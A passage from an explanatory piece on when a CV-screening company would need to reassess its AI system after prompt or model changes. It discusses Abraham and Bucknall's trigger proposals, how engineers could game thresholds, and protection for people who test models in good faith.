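The CV company could adapt these to its own dossier. The July prompt would set off the component trigger the same day, whatever its effect. The company would then rerun its tests. If the average score had moved by more than one point, it would revise the affected sections. If the failure rate for career gaps had risen from 6% to more than 8%, it would repeat the whole assessment. These limits are invented, and the law might require a new assessment sooner.

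The main objection, which Abraham and Bucknall raise themselves, is that providers can game any threshold. The company's engineers could adjust the prompt until the result on the 400 test pairs fell below 8%, while real applicants with gaps did no better. This can happen without dishonesty, since engineers naturally try to improve the number that triggers extra work. Changing the tests regularly and letting outsiders keep some of them secret would help, though Abraham and Bucknall don't expect this to solve the problem.

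A series of small changes can also get around a limit, as with the score threshold. Comparing each new configuration with the one in the original assessment, not just with the previous one, prevents this.

The component trigger is harder to game because it has no threshold, and the nightly hash comparison would enforce it automatically for the company's own files. For the hosted model, it works only if the host reports its changes, and a host that reported every routing adjustment could bury the important notices among thousands of trivial ones. Customers would therefore still need to run their own tests. Since some hosts' terms restrict benchmarking, Abraham and Bucknall also want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. That protection might not cover a company checking its own supplier for commercial reasons, because one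 of their suggested conditions is non-commercial intent.
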